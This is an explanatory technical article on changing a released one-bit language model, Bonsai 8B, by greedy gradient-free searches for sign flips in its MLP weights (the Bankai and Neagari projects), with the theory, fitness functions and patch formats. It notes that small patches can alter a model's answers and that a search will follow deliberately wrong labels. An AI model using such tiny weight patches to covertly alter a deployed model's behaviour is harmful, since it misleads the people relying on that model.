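# Changing a released binary-weight language model by searching for sign flips without gradients

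## Binary weights and what it means for a model to be frozen

Nikshep Saravanan (2026) reported in *Bankai* on 2 April that short lists of edits can change chosen answers of a language model with 8.2 billion weights. The edits only reverse the signs of weights. A program found them by trial and error, and each list was 840 to 1,116 bytes long. Before one of these lists was applied, the model gave 0 as the derivative of x⁴ + 3x²; afterwards it correctly gave 4x³ + 6x. Later that month, Steven Benjamin (2026), who goes by sbenjam1n on GitHub, released a second open-source project, *Neagari*. Benjamin ran a similar search on the same model and on a smaller one from the same family, and published a separate check of Saravanan's result.

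The model is Bonsai 8B, from the company PrismML. Like any language model, it is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Most developers store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation means storing it in fewer, which loses some accuracy. Bonsai 8B is an extreme case, with one bit per weight, which is only enough to record a sign.

### The group format

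If the model stored only a sign for each weight, every weight would have the same magnitude. Bonsai 8B therefore divides its weights into groups of 128 and gives each group one 16-bit number, the scale. Saravanan edited PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* version, whose model card says that a stored 0 means minus the scale and a stored 1 means plus the scale.

Each group of 128 weights takes 128 sign bits and a 16-bit scale, or 144 bits in all, which is 144 / 128 = 1.125 bits per weight. The model's 8.19 billion weights therefore take 1.15 GB, compared with 16.38 GB at 16 bits each.

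Decoding is easy to do by hand. Take a shortened group of eight weights with a scale of 0.02:

```
stored bit     1      1      0      1      0      0      1      0
weight       +0.02  +0.02  −0.02  +0.02  −0.02  −0.02  +0.02  −0.02
```

No weight in this group can be 0.01, 0.03 or zero. Unless the scale for the whole group changes, only the signs of the eight weights can change.

The version for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, stores two numbers per group, a scale and a bias, and MLX computes each weight as scale × bit + bias. PrismML fits its format into this by storing twice the true scale as the scale and minus the true scale as the bias. In the example those are 0.04 and −0.02, so a 0 bit gives −0.02 and a 1 bit gives 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02. Storing the bias increases the size to 1.25 bits per weight, and the whole model to 1.28 GB. The bias "carries no new information",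 according to the card thoddnn reposted in *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit* for a larger model of the same kind. Benjamin's tools work on GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, which stores only the scale. A sign bit means the same thing in both formats.

### Scores, gaps and the part of the model that the searches edit

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Bonsai 8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the difference between two logits determines how many times more likely one token is than the other.

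Saravanan builds the whole search on that difference. The logit gap for a prompt is

G = logit(correct token) − logit(wrong token).

The unedited model has a gap of +6.50 on "The capital of France is", where Paris is the correct token and London is the wrong one, so Paris is e^6.50, or about 665, times as probable as London. On "Is 97 prime? Answer:", where Yes is correct and No is wrong, the gap is −1.43, so Yes is about a quarter as probable as No.

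Measuring the gap takes one pass through the model, with no text to generate or grade, so it is practical to repeat hundreds of times. However, the gap compares only two tokens and leaves out the other 151,934. On the question about 97, Saravanan found that the model's first token was "97", not Yes or No, so the gap had little to do with what a user would have seen.

Perplexity is a broader measure. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a passage of real text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A model could get one fact wrong after an edit with almost no change in perplexity.

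Both projects edit the same part of the network. Bonsai 8B has 36 layers, and each contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. The MLP block has three weight matrices, known as gate, up and down. With x for the 4,096 numbers that describe one position, the block computes

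MLP(x) = W_down · ( silu(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x) ).

Gate and up each turn x into 12,288 numbers. The block applies silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) to the gate values, which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so each gate value scales the corresponding up value. Down turns the 12,288 products back into 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to its running description of that position.

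Saravanan counts 5,435,817,984 sign bits in these matrices (36 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288), about two thirds of all the weights in the model. Each row of the gate matrix holds 4,096 weights in 32 groups and produces one of the 12,288 gate values. Bankai's unit of change is the row flip, which reverses all the signs in one row.

### Why ordinary training has nowhere to write its results

The usual way to change a model is to train it further. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are bad, and a gradient, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each training step then moves every weight a small distance the other way:

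new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

Suppose a training step lowers a weight of +0.02 by 0.0001, to +0.0199. A binary file can store only +0.02 or −0.02 for this weight, so the new value rounds back to +0.02, and the next step starts from there. Three hundred such steps would add up to 0.03, enough to reverse the weight's sign, but rounding after each step undoes them all.

Developers who train low-bit networks commonly get around this by keeping a higher-precision copy of each weight during training. The copy accumulates the small steps, and only its sign goes into the finished file. The Bonsai 8B download contains the signs and the scales, but not these copies.

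PrismML publishes some of its models, including *Ternary-Bonsai-8B*, in an "unpacked" 16-bit form for people whose software can't read the packed files. An unpacked 27-billion-weight Bonsai also exists, since OsaurusAI's *Bonsai 27b 1bit JANG* lists one as the source of its conversion. These unpacked files hold the same few values per group as the packed ones, stored in more bits, so they aren't the missing finer-grained copy of the weights. Their 16-bit format can record a step of 0.0001 during training, but the file is many times larger and the trained result no longer fits the low-bit format.

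Saravanan overstates the case in concluding that deployed binary models are "frozen", with no mechanism for adjusting them, and that existing methods of adaptation can't be applied to them at all. The loss has a gradient for a binary model as it does for any other, and the only obstacle is that a binary weight can't store a small change. The scales and a small number of other parameters are 16-bit numbers, so training could adjust them. Gradient-based methods for adapting binary models exist. PrismML, in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, offers customers "post-training on domain-specific data" for its low-bit models.

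A released binary-weight model is frozen only in the weaker sense that its publisher has stopped training it. Anyone with write access to the file can still change its bits.

### XOR, and why ternary weights complicate it

The tool for changing them is XOR, short for "exclusive or", an operation that computers apply to two strings of bits position by position. The result is 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If one string holds the weights and the other is a mask, every 1 in the mask reverses a sign and every 0 leaves one alone. With the eight weights from before, and a mask that picks out the last four:

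```
weights    1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0
mask       0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
result     1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1
mask       0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
result     1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0     (the original weights)
```

Applying an XOR patch a second time restores the original weights because any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so the two masks cancel. This is equivalent to multiplying each flipped weight by −1 twice. Saravanan removed patches this way and measured no remaining difference in the model. A patch also doesn't slow the model down, because the patched model has the same number of weights and does the same arithmetic with them.

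Ternary models break this. A ternary weight is minus the scale, zero or plus the scale, and three values don't fit in one bit. The format described in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* gives each weight a two-bit code q, running from 0 to 3, and decodes it as (q − 1) × scale. Two bits allow four codes where the model needs three. The fourth would decode to twice the scale, and PrismML leaves it unused. XOR can land on it whichever bits the mask reverses, as these two masks show:

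| Code | Weight | After XOR with 10 | After XOR with 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −scale | 10, or +scale | 11, or +2 × scale (invalid) |
| 01 | 0 | 11, or +2 × scale (invalid) | 10, or +scale |
| 10 | +scale | 00, or −scale | 01, or 0 |

Saravanan concludes that the approach "does not extend to ternary" models. That is correct if the mask is applied to a whole row without checking for zeros. XOR with 10 swaps plus and minus correctly and fails only on the zeros. A patching program that skipped the zeros would produce only valid codes, and running it again would restore the original because the zeros would be unchanged. Replacing each code q with 2 − q has the same effect in one operation. The obstacle is therefore the encoding, and a few more lines of code remove it. Neither Saravanan nor Benjamin tested whether a search over such flips would find anything useful in a ternary model.

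### The Bonsai models

That matters more now than it did in April, because PrismML has moved to ternary weights. The company, which grew out of a Caltech research group, launched on 31 March 2026, two days before Bankai appeared, with three binary models (PrismML, 2026). These were Bonsai 8B, a 4B version of about 0.5 GB, and a 1.7B version of 0.24 GB, the smaller model that Benjamin searched. All three carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. PrismML released ternary models in the same three sizes on 16 April (*Introducing Ternary Bonsai*). In July, it offered a much larger model, Bonsai 27B, in both binary (3.9 GB) and ternary (5.9 GB) forms (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026).

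Everything PrismML has announced since is ternary. It released Bonsai 2 27B on 17 September, three smaller models (2B, 4B and 9B) on 15 October, and Bonsai 2.5 27B on 24 November. In its current documentation, the company describes the first generation, including the binary models, as superseded, but the weights can still be downloaded.

The binary models score lower on benchmarks than their full-precision counterparts, and allowing zero as a third weight value recovers about half of the difference. Over six tests, the binary Bonsai 8B averages 70.5, its ternary counterpart 75.5, and Qwen3 8B, the Alibaba model with the same architecture, 79.3 at full precision. At 27B, the corresponding averages over fifteen tests are 76.1, 80.5 and 85.0.

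PrismML stores the weights of the second generation, Bonsai 2, in a rotated form, so the program running the model must apply a matching transformation to the inputs before it multiplies. This changes the effect of some edits. Reversing the signs of a whole stored row still reverses the sign of that row's output, but reversing the signs of a single group within the row no longer corresponds to reversing the signs of 128 weights in the unrotated matrix.

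PrismML has mostly not disclosed how it makes these models. The launch release describes a "native 1-bit structure" trained on Google's chips, which sounds like training from scratch. But in the same release the chief executive, Babak Hassibi, speaks of compressing a neural network, and the company has since named Qwen3-8B as the base of the ternary 8B model and Qwen3.6 27B as the base of Bonsai 27B. PrismML's *Formats & Runtime Support* says the first ternary models were "trained with group size 128", so at least some training seems to have happened with the groups already in place. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* refers readers to a whitepaper for full training details, but an automated summary of that whitepaper, bopi-bot's *bonsai 1bit 8b*, reports no training details or compression algorithm, only a reference to proprietary Caltech intellectual property. PrismML most likely compresses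 an existing open model with some further training, using steps that outsiders can't repeat.

The obvious way to change Bonsai 8B would be to fine-tune the original Qwen3-8B at full precision and compress it again, but compressing it well is hard without PrismML's secret procedure. An August attempt to give Google's Gemma 4 31B true one-bit weights, *gemma 1bit* (2026), produced a file that loads on an old phone, but its developers rate the generated text as significantly degraded and call the work a proof of concept. The new binary models that have appeared since July have been experiments of this sort.

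## Theory: what reversing a group of signs does to the output

Editing the signs directly avoids PrismML's procedure altogether, and a short calculation gives the immediate effect of each edit.

### One group of weights

A row of a weight matrix produces one number, z, by multiplying each weight by the matching input and adding up the products. With b for a weight's sign (+1 or −1) and s for the group's scale, each group adds

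c = s × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₈x₁₂₈)

to z. Reversing all the signs in the group turns c into −c, so the row's output changes by

Δz = −2c = −2s × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₈x₁₂₈).

For example, a group of only four weights might have a scale of 0.02, signs +, +, −, + and inputs 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5. The signed sum is 0.5 − 1 − 2 + 1.5 = −1, so the group contributes −0.02 to z. Flipping the signs changes the contribution to +0.02, which raises z by 0.04. At another position in the text, the inputs might be 0.5, −1, 1 and 1.5. The signed sum is then zero, and the same flip leaves z unchanged. A flip can therefore raise z on some tokens and lower it on others, depending on the inputs.

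The change is also proportional to the scale. Saravanan found that flipping 64 high-scale rows in layer 34 moved the logit gaps 3.88 times as far, on average, as flipping 64 random rows. The formula predicts a larger effect for high-scale rows, though how much larger depends on how their scales compare with those of the random rows.

Flipping a whole gate or up row reverses 32 times as many bits as flipping one group, but typically changes z only about 5.7 times as much. This assumes that the row's 4,096 products are independent, average zero and have similar sizes, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. The typical sum is then √128 ≈ 11.3 times the size of one product for a group and √4,096 = 64 times for a row. With a scale of 0.02 and inputs of about 1, a group flip changes z by roughly 0.45 and a row flip by roughly 2.6.

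The independence assumption fails when a row responds strongly to a token. Many of the row's products then have the same sign, so flipping the whole row can have nearly 32 times the effect of flipping one group. When the groups nearly cancel on a token, flipping one group can change the output more than flipping all of them.

### Gate, up and down

What a change in z does next depends on which of the three MLP matrices the row belongs to. Flipping a whole gate row replaces z with −z, and silu has a convenient property here:

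silu(−z) = −z / (1 + e^z) = silu(z) − z.

The gate value therefore changes by exactly −z. Flipping an up row leaves the gate alone and reverses the sign of the up value, which negates the neuron's output. (A neuron here is one of the 12,288 gate–up pairs.) For an up value of 2, the neuron's output is:

| Gate input z | Unedited | Gate row flipped | Up row flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.72 | −0.28 | −5.72 |
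| −3 | −0.28 | 5.72 | 0.28 |

A gate flip nearly switches the neuron off on tokens where it was active and switches it on where it was nearly inactive. An up flip keeps the neuron active on the same tokens but reverses its contribution.

Flipping a single group in a gate row has a smaller effect than flipping the whole row, because it changes z by −2c, where c is the group's contribution to z, instead of reversing z. Around z = 3, silu has a slope of about 1.1, so a shift of 0.45 in z changes the gate value by about 0.5. Around z = −3, the slope is only −0.09, and the same shift changes the gate value by about 0.04. Group flips are therefore nearly harmless on tokens where the neuron is off, while a row flip can turn the neuron on for those tokens.

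Flipping a down row negates only one of the block's 4,096 output numbers. Flipping a gate or up row changes one neuron, and the down matrix spreads that change over all 4,096 numbers. The two changes are similar in total size. If the terms are independent and the scales are equal, the change from a down-row flip is about √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the change from an up-row flip. A down-row flip also reverses three times as many signs, because a down row has 12,288 weights in 96 groups, while an up row has 4,096 weights. Saravanan counts 4,096 bits for every flip in the Bankai patches, which is right for gate and up rows but not for down rows.

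### Why signs matter more than magnitudes

These formulas are exact for the block itself. The block's output then passes through later layers, each of which begins with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a fixed length. RMSNorm removes any change that only makes the vector longer or shorter. To a first approximation, it passes on only the transverse part of a change, the part at right angles to the original vector.

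*A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) uses this property to compare sign flips with changes of magnitude. Its simplified block multiplies an input by a matrix W₁, applies ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix W₂ and then applies RMSNorm. Lei either reverses the sign of each weight in W₁ with probability p, or moves every weight in W₁ away from zero by the same small amount. That amount is chosen so that the expected sum of squared changes is the same in both cases.

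According to the theorem, for very wide matrices and very small p, sign flips produce π / (π − 2) ≈ 2.75 times as much energy (squared length) in the transverse change in the output as the sign-preserving change does. Moving every weight away from zero is similar to scaling up the whole matrix. With Gaussian weights, a share 2/π of the resulting energy, about 64%, lies along the existing output, where RMSNorm removes it, and 36% remains. For sign flips, only a share p lies along the output, so nearly all the energy remains. The total energies before RMSNorm are almost equal, so the ratio is about 1 / 0.363 ≈ 2.75. In simulations with matrices 2,048 wide, Lei measured a ratio of 2.64 when 1% of the signs flipped and 2.30 when 10% did, both within 6% of the theory.

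The proof assumes that the weights of both matrices are independent draws from a normal distribution, no single input is large compared with the rest, the activation is ReLU, and only the first matrix is disturbed. Bonsai 8B has a gated SiLU block and binary weights. The comparison partly fails for binary weights because, if every weight in W₁ has the same magnitude, moving them all away from zero by the same amount multiplies the matrix by a constant. RMSNorm removes this effect entirely in Lei's model, so the ratio has no finite value. The figure of 2.75 therefore helps to explain why a network can still work after losing its weights' magnitudes, but it isn't an estimate of anything in Bonsai.

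Real transformers also add each block's output to the running description instead of passing it on alone. When Lei tested this with random weights in a simpler, one-matrix block, the ratio fell from 3.59 to 1.36. The advantage does not multiply with depth either. Lei passed disturbances through six layers of weights from TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion weights, using ReLU in place of the model's own gate, and the ratio fell from 3.49 to 2.97. If the advantage multiplied, six layers at 2.75 each would give a factor of about 437.

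Sign flips in a trained model have more effect when the inputs are uneven. Some input positions usually have much larger values than the rest, and flipping the sign of a weight that multiplies one of them changes the output more. Lei calculates that if one of n inputs has a share α² of the total squared length, a flip on that input has roughly nα² times the energy of an average flip. In TinyLlama, with at most 0.5% of the signs flipped, flips on the 5% of inputs with the largest values raised the loss about ten times as much as the same number of flips elsewhere. The predicted ratio was 7 to 10.

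Lei's results at a 5% flip rate are harder to use. About 2.41 million flips on those same large inputs give a perplexity of 41,727 in one comparison and 26.1 in another. The low-rate results are the better guide to small patches anyway.

They also suggest where group flips should have the most effect in Bonsai 8B. Each group covers 128 fixed input positions, so the weight for an input that is usually large falls in the same one of the 32 groups in every gate and up row of a layer. Flipping that group should change the output more than flipping the others, and a search that samples by scale alone would not account for this.

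### Signs that training rarely changes

Although signs matter so much, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found in *Sign Lock-In* that training mostly leaves them unchanged. The starting signs are random, because developers initialize a network with small random numbers, about half of them negative. Sakai and Ichikawa trained a 12-layer transformer for 5,000 steps on a synthetic task and tracked the share of weights whose sign differed from the one they started with. This share rose early in training and typically stayed well below one half, the value it would reach if the signs had been redrawn at random.

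The explanation is that a weight must pass through zero to change its sign, and each training step is small. A weight that has moved clear of zero seldom comes back. Sakai and Ichikawa prove a bound on the number of times a weight crosses from clearly positive to clearly negative or the reverse:

P(at least k crossings) ≤ h × g^(k−1),

plus a small allowance for unusually large steps. Here h is the probability that the weight comes close to zero at all, and g limits the probability that it returns after leaving. If both were 0.1, for instance, at most one weight in a thousand would cross three times.

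Both fitted values fell as Sakai and Ichikawa enlarged the network from about 30 million to 12.9 billion weights. Those runs lasted only 1,000 steps on a small file of Shakespeare, with one short passage per step, so they are weak evidence about a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens. Binary networks also train differently, although Sakai and Ichikawa cite earlier reports that fewer than half of the signs change in those networks too.

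The sign matrices of trained models also look random. Sakai and Ichikawa examined TinyLlama and two image models and found that their sign matrices had nearly the same singular values (a standard summary of a matrix's structure) as matrices of random signs. Small patches contained close to one bit of information per sign, so the signs can hardly be compressed. If the binary Bonsai 8B began as Qwen3-8B, as the ternary version did, many of its signs may be unchanged from the random numbers with which Alibaba started training.

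A sign that looks random can still be indispensable, because training adjusts the magnitudes, and every other layer, to work with the signs that happen to be there. Sakai and Ichikawa write in the lay summary of *Sign Lock-In* that the signs "are not really learned", but it doesn't follow that they can be changed freely.

Lei calculated how much the direction of a row of weights depends on its signs. The squared cosine between two lists of weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a long Gaussian row keeps its signs but loses its magnitudes, its squared cosine with the original is about 0.64. Lei measured averages between 0.61 and 0.63 in five trained models. Keeping the magnitudes and redrawing the signs at random gives an average of 3 / (n + 2) for a row of n weights, which is 0.0007 when n is 4,096.

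Flipping every sign in a row of the up matrix negates one neuron's output, and flipping the matching column of the down matrix negates it again, so doing both leaves the model's output unchanged. This guarantees one free choice of sign for each of Bonsai 8B's 442,368 MLP neurons, or only about 0.008% of the sign bits in the MLP matrices.

Under sign lock-in, training seldom tries the opposite sign for a weight far from zero, so there is no reason to think every sign in the finished model is the best one. Some flips should therefore help with some tasks. Sakai and Ichikawa did not analyse what fixed signs contribute to a network's abilities, and their results don't show how many helpful flips exist or how much each would help.

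### How many flips should help?

A rough answer follows from the flip formula. It is an inference from the arithmetic above, not a published result. Let G be the average logit gap over some set of prompts. For small changes, G responds to each weight w in proportion to its slope, ∂G/∂w. Flipping a group changes every weight in it by −2w, so

ΔG ≈ −2 × (sum of w × ∂G/∂w over the group).

The sum of these effects over all 393,216 groups in one gate matrix is −2 times the rate at which G rises as the whole matrix is scaled up. If making every weight 1% larger raises G by 0.01, that rate is 1, so the effects add up to −2 and average about −0.000005. Unless nearly all the flips change G in the same direction, individual effects will be much larger than this average and will mostly cancel. If they are also spread fairly evenly around zero, **about half of all group flips should raise G**.

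The same holds for any average of gaps, since an average of roughly linear effects is also roughly linear. This approximation holds for small improvements, but it doesn't show whether any of them would change an answer.

Several things would push the share below half. Training has already raised the scores of many correct tokens, so flips may tend to lower gaps on questions the model answers well. Large flips, particularly row flips in the gate matrix, are less likely to behave linearly. Some single flips can also severely damage a network.

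A penalty for harm to control prompts also lowers the share of flips that a search keeps. Suppose there is one target gap and one control gap, and each flip changes them by independent, normally distributed amounts of the same typical size. If the penalty is twice any loss on the control, the search would keep about 32% of flips. The figure would differ with more controls or correlated changes.

Benjamin measured acceptance rates of 27 to 47% on Bonsai 8B with such penalties in place. Rates in this range don't require any special structure in the trained model, because the argument that about half of flips raise G assumes only that their effects are small, roughly linear and balanced around zero. If those conditions also hold in a network with random weights, about half of its flips should raise G too, before any penalty.

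## The search procedure, step by step

If about half of all small flips help, a program can find useful ones by trying flips one at a time and keeping those that work, which is all Bankai's search does. Computer scientists call this greedy hill climbing because it takes any step that improves the result and never looks further ahead.

### The loop

For the arithmetic patch, Saravanan wrote six target probes, all short questions such as "7 * 8 =", and four control probes on general knowledge. The program then follows these steps:

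1. Run the unedited model on all ten probes and record each logit gap. These are the baselines, and they stay fixed for the whole search.
2. Draw one row from the MLP matrices of a few chosen layers, favouring rows with large scales.
3. Reverse every sign in that row.
4. Run the edited model on the probes and measure the gaps again.
5. Combine the changes in the gaps into one number, the fitness.
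6. If the fitness is higher than it was before the flip, keep the flip. If not, reverse the row again, which restores it exactly.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of trials.

Kept flips stay in place, so the program tests each new row on a model that already has all the earlier flips. A flip that helped early on may do harm later, and the program would detect this only if it drew the same row again. That is unlikely, because the five layers Saravanan searched have 122,880 gate and up rows in total and the arithmetic search made 200 draws.

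The loop also misses pairs of flips that help only in combination, because it rejects whichever flip it tries first. Saravanan acknowledges that a greedy search can get stuck this way and proposes fixing this with population-based search, which develops many patches at once and mixes them.

### The fitness function

Bankai computes the fitness as

fitness = mean(target gap − target baseline) − λ × mean(max(0, control baseline − control gap)).

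The first term is the average gain on the targets. The second is a penalty for damage to the controls, weighted by λ (lambda). Because the penalty uses the larger of zero and the loss, a control whose gap has risen does not affect the fitness.

The finished arithmetic patch is a convenient example, because Saravanan published the gaps for every probe. These are the six targets:

| Prompt | Correct / wrong | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
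|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = | 2 / 3 | +1.37 | +2.37 | +1.00 |
| 2 + 2 = | 4 / 5 | +0.07 | +1.58 | +1.50 |
| 7 * 8 = | 56 / 54 | −0.31 | +1.35 | +1.66 |
| The square root of 144 is | 12 / 14 | +1.54 | +1.34 | −0.20 |
| If x = 3, then x^2 = | 9 / 8 | +3.14 | +3.77 | +0.64 |
| 100 / 4 = | 25 / 20 | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.25 |

The six changes add up to 4.35, an average gain of 0.725. The four controls (the capitals of France and Japan, the colour of the sky, and what Einstein is famous for) rose by 0.46, 0.75, 0.14 and 0.35. None fell, so the penalty is zero and the fitness is 0.725. The patch contains 72 flips, so this is about 0.01 per flip.

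The average doesn't show how individual prompts changed. For 100 / 4, the model already ranked the wrong answer, 20, above 25, and the patch widened that difference. Only 7 * 8 went from a negative gap to a positive one. Most of the gain went to prompts whose gaps were already positive, where a larger gap doesn't change which of the two tokens the model ranks higher. Benjamin later wrote a fitness function that concentrates on probes close to the decision boundary instead.

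Ignoring gains on the controls keeps the search focused on arithmetic. If the formula rewarded these gains at the same rate as it penalises losses, the average control gain of 0.425 would be doubled and add 0.85 to the fitness, more than all the progress on arithmetic. The search could then score well by making the model more confident in facts such as Paris being the capital of France.

Control gains still matter indirectly because the program measures losses from the original baseline. A control that has risen can fall back to where it started without a penalty. The France prompt ended 0.46 above its baseline, so a later flip could have lowered it by that much with no penalty.

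The controls also preserve the model's mistakes. On the Einstein prompt, the unedited model scored "evolution" well above "relativity", with a gap of −4.26. The fitness function penalises a patch for making this mistake worse but does not reward it for correcting the mistake.

### Low and high values of λ

Saravanan set λ to 2. With six targets and four controls, a drop of 1 in a single control lowers the fitness by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and one target would have to rise by 3 to make up for it. In the calculus patch, the six targets gained 0.738 on average, nearly half of it from the derivative of x⁴ + 3x². One of the five controls, the formula for water, fell by 0.02, so the penalty was only 2 × 0.02 / 5 = 0.008, leaving a fitness of 0.73.

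Values of λ between 1.5 and 3 gave similar patches. Below 1, the search accepted flips that damaged the controls, because a modest gain on the targets outweighed the damage. Above 4, it accepted very few flips.

A high λ makes the search reject most flips. As a rough estimate, suppose that any loss on any control rules out a flip, and that each of the four controls is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Only one flip in 16 would then lower none of the controls, and about half of those would raise the targets, so the search would keep roughly 3% of flips. It can keep more once some controls have risen above their baselines, but with a high λ that takes many trials.

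### Choosing which rows to try

Saravanan picked the layers to search with a separate experiment. For each of the 36 layers in turn, the program reversed every sign in all three MLP matrices and measured how far the gaps moved on eight prompts. Layer 34, the second to last (numbering starts at 0), had the largest effect, moving the gaps by an average of 9.0 in either direction. Layers 0 to 4 moved the gaps by 3.2 to 7.2, and layers 17 to 21 by only 0.7 to 1.6. The patch searches used rows from layers 1 to 4 and layer 34.

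This experiment tested less than it appears to. Reversing a whole up matrix and a whole down matrix together leaves the block's output unchanged, for the same reason that reversing one neuron's up row and down column does. Only the reversal of the gate matrix remains:

W_down · ( silu(−W_gate · x) × (W_up · x) ).

The results therefore show how sensitive each layer is to a reversed gate matrix. They give no direct information about flips in the up and down matrices.

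Reversing a layer can have a large effect without being helpful. Reversing layer 34 raised the gap on a physics prompt by 13.80 and lowered it on a code-completion prompt by 15.90. The ranking of layers also depends on the prompts. When Saravanan repeated the experiment with calculus prompts, layers 5, 6 and 10 mattered a lot, but the calculus searches had left out all three.

Within the chosen layers, the program draws rows at random, with larger-scale rows more likely to be drawn. A test in layer 34 supports this weighting, since high-scale rows moved the gaps by 0.459 on average and random rows by 0.118.

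Saravanan describes this as making the search 3.88 times more efficient, but the experiment did not measure efficiency. The experiment counted movement in both directions, in one layer, with all 64 rows flipped at once. A flip with a larger effect can lower fitness as well as raise it. Measuring efficiency would require running the search with and without the weighting and comparing the fitness after the same number of trials.

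### Screening and running time

The calculus search added a shortcut that checked each flip on the two worst probes first and undid it without running the rest if it looked unpromising on those two. At the outset, the probes with the worst logit gaps were the integral of x² (−1.68) and whether 97 is prime (−1.43). The second is an odd probe to rely on because its gap had so little to do with the model's actual answer.

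Screening rejected 31 of the 300 flips. It uses two of the 11 probes in a full test, so each rejection saved at most nine runs, or 279 out of 3,300 in total. That is about 8%, and only if the program reuses the two screening results when a flip passes. Screening could also reject a flip that would have helped the other four targets.

The running times show no obvious benefit either. Saravanan ran everything on an Apple M3 computer with 24 GB of memory, the sort of hardware found in a laptop:

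| Search | Probes (targets + controls) | Trials | Flips kept | Time | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 + 4 | 200 | 72 | 7.5 min | 2.3 |
| Calculus, with screening | 6 + 5 | 300 | 70 | 13 min | 2.6 |
| Calculus, more probes | 60 + 5 | 300 | 93 | 67 min | 13.4 |

All three took between 0.2 and 0.25 seconds per probe, so the running time is roughly proportional to the number of probes times the number of trials. The model needed about 3 GB of memory and the search another 2 GB. The binary Bonsai 27B that PrismML released in July has a little over three times as many weights, so 200 trials with ten probes might take 25 minutes on the same computer.

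A search without gradients can also avoid running the whole model for every flip. In *Tree-Ising*, Salloum and Ali (2026) repaired a small 16-bit model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. They recorded the inputs to two of its layers and used them to calculate how each possible edit, either a sign flip or a multiplication by a power of two, would change the layer's output. Simulated annealing, a randomised search that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a dead end, then chose a combination of edits for each row. The whole procedure took 31 minutes and changed 112,630 individually selected weights, far more than Bankai could test one by one in that time. The method's weakness is that it uses the calculation as a proxy for the model's behaviour, whereas Bankai measures at least some of that behaviour directly.

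### Why the patch is so small

The arithmetic patch takes up 864 bytes and reverses 294,912 signs, about 0.005% of the bits in the MLP matrices. Stored as a mask with one bit for every MLP weight, it would need 679 MB, nearly all of it zeros. Bankai stores only the address of each row. One entry in a patch file looks like this:

```
{"layer": 2, "proj": "gate_proj", "row": 5414}
```

Each flip reverses all 4,096 signs in a row, so a patch entry only needs to identify the row. Three four-byte numbers are enough for the layer, the matrix and the row, so 72 flips take 72 × 12 = 864 bytes. The readable text version takes about 50 characters per flip. Giving each of Bonsai 8B's 1,032,192 MLP rows a single 20-bit number would reduce the patch to 180 bytes.

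The patch file is small because its instructions are simple, but they change 294,912 of the model's bits. A small file makes it easier to store or send hundreds of patches, but it doesn't reduce the number of changes for someone who has to edit the bits one at a time.

### How Neagari differs

Neagari keeps the basic loop but flips one weight group at a time instead of a whole row, so each trial reverses 128 signs where Bankai reverses 4,096. The smaller unit gives the search much finer control and far more candidates, with about 42.5 million groups in Bonsai 8B's MLP matrices.

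Benjamin searched for patches in five areas, in this order:

| Area | λ | Control probes | Flips tried | Flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 1.5 | 33 | 1,000 | 469 |
| Following instructions | 1.0 | 35 | 1,000 | 414 |
| Tool calling | 1.0 | 40 | 500 | 233 |
| Mathematics | 2.0 | 40 | 200 | 54 |
| Coding | 0.75 | 40 | 200 | 68 |

The kept flips reverse at most 1,238 × 128 = 158,464 signs, so all five patches together change about half as many bits as Bankai's arithmetic patch. The five patches use more storage per changed bit because each address covers only 128 signs. A later Neagari patch for the 1.7B model, aimed at two prompts, takes 13 KB.

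Neagari has eight to ten times as many controls as Bankai's arithmetic search. This protects a wider range of behaviour but can leave each control less protected. If Neagari averages control losses as Bankai does, a drop of 1 in a single control adds a penalty of 2.0 / 40 = 0.05 in the mathematics search and 0.75 / 40 ≈ 0.02 in the coding search, compared with 0.5 in Bankai. A flip could seriously damage one control and still pass if it had little effect on the others.

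Benjamin calls the settings post-hoc choices and warns that the results also depend on the order of the searches. The later searches probably started from a model that already included the earlier patches. If so, the coding patch might behave differently on its own.

Both projects accept a user's own file of prompts, each with a "correct" and a "wrong" token. Neither program can check whether the labels are true. If a user lists London as the correct capital of France, the search looks for flips that favour London.

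### Patches to the scales

Neagari also includes a separate set of patches, again one for each of the five areas, that change the scales but not the signs. Bankai does not change the scales, although Saravanan suggests that changing them could give finer control.

A scale is a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa sets where the number lies between that power and the next. For example, a scale of 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. Neagari's scale patches edit only the mantissa, so they can't flip a weight's sign or move its scale outside the range between those two powers.

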